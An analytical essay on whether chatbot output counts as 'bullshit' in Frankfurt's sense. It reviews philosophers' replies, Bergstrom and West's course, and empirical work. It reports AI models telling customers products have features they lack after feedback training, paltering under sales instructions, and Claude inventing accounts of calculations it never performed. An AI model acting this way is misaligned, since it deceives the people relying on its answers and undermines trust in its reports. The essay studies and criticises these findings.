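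Fisher requires very little of the check, however. The checked answer needn't be true and the sources needn't be good, because people who trust poor evidence aren't bullshitting when they repeat what it led them to believe. But those people believe what they say, while a program that copies the first page it finds is only copying. A person who did that without caring whether the page was any good would be quite close to Frankfurt's idea of a bullshitter. Fisher's account would be more convincing if it required the check to have some chance of catching a mistake.

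She illustrates the change she hopes for with a small test. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described one, set in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and Major emerging soaked but smiling. When she gave it the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of the event and that she might be misremembering. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers.

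She retracts this in a footnote, because other users could still get false accounts from the same or similar prompts. Two answers would have been weak evidence anyway, since chatbots choose their words partly at random. The November answer also doesn't show that ChatGPT had checked anything. A program can produce the sentence "there is no historical record" by prediction alone, and if ChatGPT did so, its correct answer was also mindless bullshitting.

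### Function, teaching and the choice of word

Routledge argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) that the earlier replies either miss the Glasgow argument or answer only part of it. He counts Fisher's reply among these, along with *Cut the crap* (2025) by Gunkel and Coghlan, which appeared in the same journal. His criticism of Fisher is fair in one respect, because she replaces the definition of bullshit, while he wants to defeat the argument on its own terms.

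Routledge's own rebuttal depends on what it means for a thing to have a function. He draws on the philosopher Larry Wright, who held in 1973 that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts both thump and pump blood, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals have hearts. On this view, it isn't obvious that ChatGPT's function is only to sound human, since people keep using it, and OpenAI keeps running it, partly because many of its answers are right. Routledge also draws on Houkes and Vermaas, who connect an artefact's function with the plan for using it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves report that companies want chatbots to replace web search and assist doctors, and both plans require accuracy.

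The Glasgow philosophers could answer that a newspaper's horoscope column also survives because readers like it, and that planning to use something as a source of facts doesn't make it one. They would also have to argue that ChatGPT is popular mainly because of how it sounds. That is a claim about users and products, and nobody can establish it from the mathematics of next-word prediction.

For his other argument, Routledge presents evidence that the word "bullshit" does harm in university teaching, where it conflicts with current views of good practice and undermines efforts to reduce the damage from AI use. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a short version of his case published in Times Higher Education in November 2025, he notes that the Glasgow authors had hoped their framing would deter students from using chatbots. Harm in the classroom doesn't show that the Glasgow paper is wrong about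 ChatGPT, since an accurate description can still be unhelpful to students. But its authors recommended the word partly for its effects on policymakers and the public, and evidence of bad effects counts against that recommendation. They could reply that the word needn't put students off altogether and can also warn them to check answers that look right.

Tigard's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025) offers a brief guide to when calling bullshit on an AI program is a good idea and when it might not be. Tigard asks people who do this to understand how language models work, what they produce, and what bullshit is.

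The charge also fits some kinds of output better than others. ChatGPT often apologises when a user points out a mistake, and *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply there, because nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion should. Extending the concept to cover apologies made without regard for the wrong in question would make it broader than Frankfurt's. Hicks, Humphries and Slater say they are keeping to his framework, so they could limit their claim that every output is bullshit to statements of fact.

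Jeremy Wyatt would drop Frankfurt altogether. In the slides for a talk, Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes that an account of bullshit for language models should look squarely at the quality of what they produce. This avoids every dispute about minds, functions and designers. It also gives different verdicts:

| Answer to a factual question | Hicks, Humphries and Slater | Fisher | Judging by output quality |
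|---|---|---|---|
| False, by prediction alone | Bullshit | Mindless bullshitting | Probably bullshit |
| True, by prediction alone | Bullshit | Mindless bullshitting | Probably not |
| False, copied from a bad source | Bullshit | Not bullshitting | Probably bullshit |

Wyatt's approach is weakest on the true answer in the middle row, because a lucky guess can be as good an output as a checked answer. But anyone can assess an answer's quality without knowing how the program works, which few users know.

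### Readers

Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* reported on the "runaway success" of "ChatGPT is bullshit" in 2024, during a marking season when universities were finding AI-written work in many student scripts. Some academics had started to call such work "botshit", a word Routledge uses in his title. Routledge writes that the 2024 paper "swept academia".

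The paper's authors took their case to a wider public that July, in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. Blame had been a minor question in the paper, which cites the journalist Benj Edwards's worry that talk of hallucination lets companies blame the model for its errors and avoid responsibility themselves. But calling the model a bullshitter could have the same effect if people take the model to be the culprit. Bergstrom and Ogbunu's sentence about designers is clearer about who is responsible than the paper's title.

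By March 2025, many philosophers had argued for calling AI output bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, according to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*. In September 2024, Pantsar and Fabry, who criticize the term, named hallucinating, confabulating and bullshitting as the most popular metaphors for chatbot mistakes. In the version they published in *Synthese* in 2026, they name only hallucinating and bullshitting.

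## Bergstrom's 2025 course and tests of whether models disregard truth

In February 2025 Bergstrom and Jevin West built *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, a free online course based on the argument. Its 18 lessons, which take five to ten minutes each, start with how language models work and go on to how they may affect search, writing, science and democracy. The instructor guide, *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, describes it as a humanities course about when and why to use chatbots and, above all, why not to.

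Lesson 2, *The Nature of Bullshit*, restates the 2023 essay's case and goes further. The essay said that a model doesn't know whether its output is true. Lesson 2 says that models have "no ground truth", no underlying model of physics and no rules of logic, and that their words don't refer to anything in the world.

Bergstrom and West also say that models are useful because of their "superhuman ability to bullshit". This is hard to accept because an ability to sound convincing doesn't explain how accurate OpenAI's o3 model was in one of their own examples. The instructor guide describes a game in which players guess where a street photograph was taken. Bergstrom and West came within five miles of the right spot in Athens, and o3 came within two.

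The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) lists the course as a resource for teaching and for reflecting on one's own use of AI. In a short notice, the educator Stephen Downes (2025) liked its presentation and summed up the first lesson as "So, not oracles". In 2026 Bergstrom gave a talk about the course in Copenhagen, *Modern day oracles or bullshit machines*, and another with nearly the same title at the University of Idaho on 13 April. The abstracts describe it as a course for every college freshman and interested high school student, but don't include figures for how many people have taken it.

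### Whether models only guess the next word

In Lesson 1, *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, Bergstrom and West ask readers to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow returning home to the ____. Most people answer "barn", and so does ChatGPT. Bergstrom and West say that guessing the next word like this is basically all a language model does.

In July 2025 the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit objected that "guessing the next word" misdescribes newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer. These models still produce text one word-piece at a time, so the description isn't literally false, but it leaves out how they arrive at each word. Kalai and colleagues remark that, from a statistical standpoint, the autocomplete view of language models matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time.

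In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested how far ahead a model plans. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit", the word that would end that line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They had expected to find no such planning.

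Shallit's objection is stronger when applied to training. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for being right as well as for predicting text, because they can check whether a proof is valid or code runs. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that such checks provide convenient training signals for reasoning models. Truth then affects training directly, at least in those subjects.

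Reasoning text can also fix particular errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, reliably gets such questions right by spelling out the word and checking each letter.

Bergstrom and West had given up part of the disputed claim before Shallit wrote. According to their *Changelog*, on 13 February 2025, after readers objected, they deleted a sentence from Lesson 1 saying that models don't engage in logical reasoning. In the new version, they write that models don't reason the way people do. But in the principle at the end of the lesson, they still warn students against thinking that models "are capable of logical reasoning", and in Lesson 2 they still say that models have no rules of logic.

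Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, defends a view closer to the original lesson. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the intermediate text works like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. His laboratory found that replacing correct intermediate text with wrong or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. The companies keep their models' raw reasoning text private, which makes the dispute hard for outsiders to settle.

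### The Bullshit Index

Whether a model disregards the truth is partly an empirical question. In *Machine Bullshit* (July 2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley proposed a way to measure this disregard. They look at which outcomes a model's behaviour favours and how the model internally represents the facts, and they reject Bergstrom and Ogbunu's reliance on the designers' intent.

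For each statement, the researchers need two numbers. The first, p, is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question. The second, y, is 1 if the model claims in its ordinary answer that the statement is true, and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is then

BI = 1 − |r|, with r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average p for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements it claims are true, and r is the correlation between estimates and claims.

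Suppose a shop's chatbot gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it tells customers that the first two are true and the others false, μ₁ is 0.8, μ₀ is 0.2, σ is about 0.32 and q is 0.5. The correlation is about 0.95, and the index is about 0.05. If the chatbot reverses all four claims, the correlation is about −0.95 and the index is still about 0.05. This fits Frankfurt's view that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, keeps track of the truth. If the chatbot calls the first and last statements true and the middle two false, both averages are 0.5, so the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

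The last case also shows a weakness of the index, which is 1 whether the chatbot ignored its estimates or followed them closely, telling the truth about two statements and lying about the other two. If the chatbot says that all four statements are true, the index is undefined because there are no "false" claims to average, even though a salesman who says yes to every question is clearly bullshitting.

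The main experiment used Marketplace, a set of 1,200 shopping scenarios in which the customer sees only the prices and the assistant also has details of the products. The researchers wrote three versions of each scenario, in which the assistant's information said that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, said that it lacked the feature, or did not say. They tested two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after human-feedback training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature this often:

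| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Doesn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). *Machine Bullshit* attributes the rise mainly to the models' claims moving away from their estimates, not to the estimates getting worse. The three percentages after training differed, so the claims still depended somewhat on the facts.

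Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After the training, all four were more common in Marketplace and in BullshitEval, a new set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 assistant roles. Paltering increased by 57.8% in Marketplace but only 7.9% in BullshitEval. A third set, on political questions, also showed small increases.

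Larger models also had these problems. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step increased its empty rhetoric by 20.9% and its paltering by 11.5%. When the researchers told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These counts are weaker evidence of indifference to truth than the index is. Paltering requires attention to the truth, because the speaker has to pick true statements that mislead, so Frankfurt would probably consider it closer to lying. Weasel words can express appropriate caution, especially about political opinions. The researchers used another model, o3-mini, to label the answers, and it agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time. But the judges hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the agreement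 expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

In some scenarios, the instructions also told the assistant to sell something. In one, GPT-4o-mini had to sell a used red car with a misfiring engine. It mentioned the misfires, but opened with the car's "vibrant color" and suggested that the repair might be easy. The people who wrote the instructions supplied the aim of persuading the customer, much as Bergstrom and Ogbunu's account describes.

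*Machine Bullshit* also reports index scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on BullshitEval, which would mean almost total indifference to truth. Those scores come only from scenarios in which the assistant had bad news to disclose. A model that always disclosed it would make the same claim every time, so its index would be undefined. If a model's estimates hardly vary, there is also little variation for its claims to correlate with. The correlations printed beside the scores, −0.48 and −0.13, are about ten times too large to produce those scores under the index's formula. The comparison of models before and after training is much better evidence.

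### What the index means for Bergstrom's argument

The index presupposes that a model has some internal estimate of what is true, from which its claims can depart. Bergstrom and West deny this, writing in Lesson 1 that models lack even "a fundamental sense of truth and falsehood".

They could reply that the estimate is only another output, which the researchers get by asking the same question in multiple-choice form. The index would then measure whether two ways of asking produce the same answer. In Marketplace, the relevant facts are also in the instructions, so the test shows that a model can use information it has been given, not that it knows about the world. Both points are fair, but the experiment still shows that the models could use the product details to answer accurately and did so much less often after training.

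This weakens the claim that disregard for truth follows from next-word prediction, because the models predicted words both before and after the training. It supports the other half of Bergstrom's argument, about the makers, because they decide what to reward. The course moved in this direction too in April 2026, when, according to the *Changelog*, Bergstrom and West added an explanation of human-feedback training to Lesson 1. They describe this training as teaching machines "what humans want to hear from them".

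Human feedback doesn't always have this effect. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can look up a popular myth, whereas the Marketplace customers had no way to check whether the product had the feature.

### Signs of truth inside a model

Anthropic's researchers have looked more directly for internal signs of knowledge. Claude has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default, and a signal for familiar names switches that circuit off. This mechanism is evidence about whether the model guesses indiscriminately. Anthropic reports that Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, Claude quite consistently said that Batkin plays chess, which shows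 that the signal helps cause the answer.

The signal measures familiarity rather than truth, so it is sometimes wrong. A better test of Lesson 2's claim that a model's words are "just words in statistically-likely orders" is to ask Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step representing Texas, and when they replaced it with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Claude was relying on two facts to answer the question, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

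The same research also supports Bergstrom and West's claim in Lesson 6, *No, They Aren't Doing That*, that models can't report how or why they produced an answer. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, but inside the model one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Anthropic calls this "what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt would call bullshitting". When the researchers supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it and invented steps that led there.

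But when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the reasoning it wrote matched its internal steps. Lesson 6 is therefore too broad if it means that models' accounts of their reasoning are never accurate. The method used to trace the internal steps captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce artefacts.

Lesson 6 also calls the running commentary that reasoning models display ("I'm analyzing...") a classic example of bullshit, because it is meant to impress rather than inform. That may be true of the messages users see, but developers train models to produce the underlying reasoning text because it improves the answers. Much of that text may still have little effect. Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions.

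OpenAI's results on when models decline to answer provide a different kind of evidence. The SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues report imply that, when it answered, the older o4-mini was right about 24% of the time (24 of every 99 answers), and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46% (22 of every 48). If the newer model had declined at random, it would have been right about 46% of the time even if it had answered every question, nearly twice the older model's rate. More likely, it declined mainly where it would have been wrong, which requires some internal sign of whether an answer is right.

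Models had such signs before anyone trained them to decline. Kalai and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that GPT-4, before reinforcement learning, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't knowledge, since a program that gives each of four options 25% is calibrated too. But GPT-4's probabilities varied in ways that carried information about which answers were correct.

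The newest models less often fill gaps in their knowledge with false answers. In Artificial Analysis's 2026 test, Gemini 4 Argon gave a false answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right, which implies that it declined to answer nearly all the rest. In Lesson 5, *Hard to understand, harder to fix*, Bergstrom and West say that eliminating fabrication "may be outright impossible" and that we have little ability to explain it. Fabrication does persist, but explanations of it have improved a good deal, and developers can evidently reduce it by changing what they reward.

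### Alone, with search, and with a checker

Search gives a model access to facts missing from its training text, but doesn't ensure that the model uses them well. According to the *Changelog*, Bergstrom and West added a study in March 2025 in which commercial chatbots with web search gave wrong or non-existent sources between 37% (Perplexity) and 94% (Grok) of the time. Those products have since changed, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards guessing whenever a search finds nothing definite.

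A search can also return an unreliable page. In January 2025 Bergstrom and West asked Google what $50 an hour comes to in a year, and its AI summary gave an average of $67,254. At 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, it would come to $104,000. In *The First-Step Fallacy*, Lesson 16, they trace the number in the summary to a recruitment site that will produce a salary distribution for almost any job title, including "bullshit machinist". The summary might count as checked under Fisher's criterion because it came from a source, but nobody had checked it by multiplying.

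Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, is a much stricter test. It accepts a proof only if every step follows logically, however convincing the text sounds. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both came with Lean versions. Anyone who trusts Lean and agrees that the formal statement expresses the theorem can accept such a proof without trusting the model.

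Lean can reject a bad proof, but it doesn't find a good one. This weakens the argument one could make that the regard for truth belongs to Lean and the model just guesses until a proof passes. Models can also sometimes solve problems without Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt. When Quanta asked whether Lean had helped, Bubeck replied that the model reasons like a human and that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

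These results make "no rules of logic" a poor description of what models can produce, but they don't refute Kambhampati, whose theory is about how models find their answers. Lesson 16 had mocked the expectation that models which "can't do math yet" would keep getting better, and predicted that they would "improve somewhat" before reaching fundamental limits. Models did keep getting better at mathematics, as the optimists expected. Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no tool like Lean to check answers, so a doctor asking about a drug regimen still depends on sources and on the model's own signs of whether it is right.

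### Which word people use

"Bullshit" has not replaced "hallucination". OpenAI's researchers used "hallucinate" in the title of their 2025 paper, and a rating scale published in 2026 is called the System Hallucination Scale. *Machine Bullshit* uses both words and treats hallucination as one form of a wider problem. It uses the index to distinguish honest mistakes, where a model's claims follow its estimates of what is true, from bullshit, where they don't.

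Anthropic also uses both terms. It says Claude hallucinates when it invents facts about a person whose name it recognises, and bullshits when it claims to have done a calculation that it hasn't. Quanta Magazine, also discussing models' accounts of their reasoning, asks whether AI reasoning can "somehow be both BS and not". Some writers use "bullshit" more narrowly than Bergstrom proposed, while "hallucination" remains the usual word for a false answer.

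Bergstrom and West still tell teachers that "hallucination" makes the machines seem human and excuses their mistakes. But they use the word themselves, in quotation marks, in Lesson 5, which says that models "fabricate, or 'hallucinate', prolifically".
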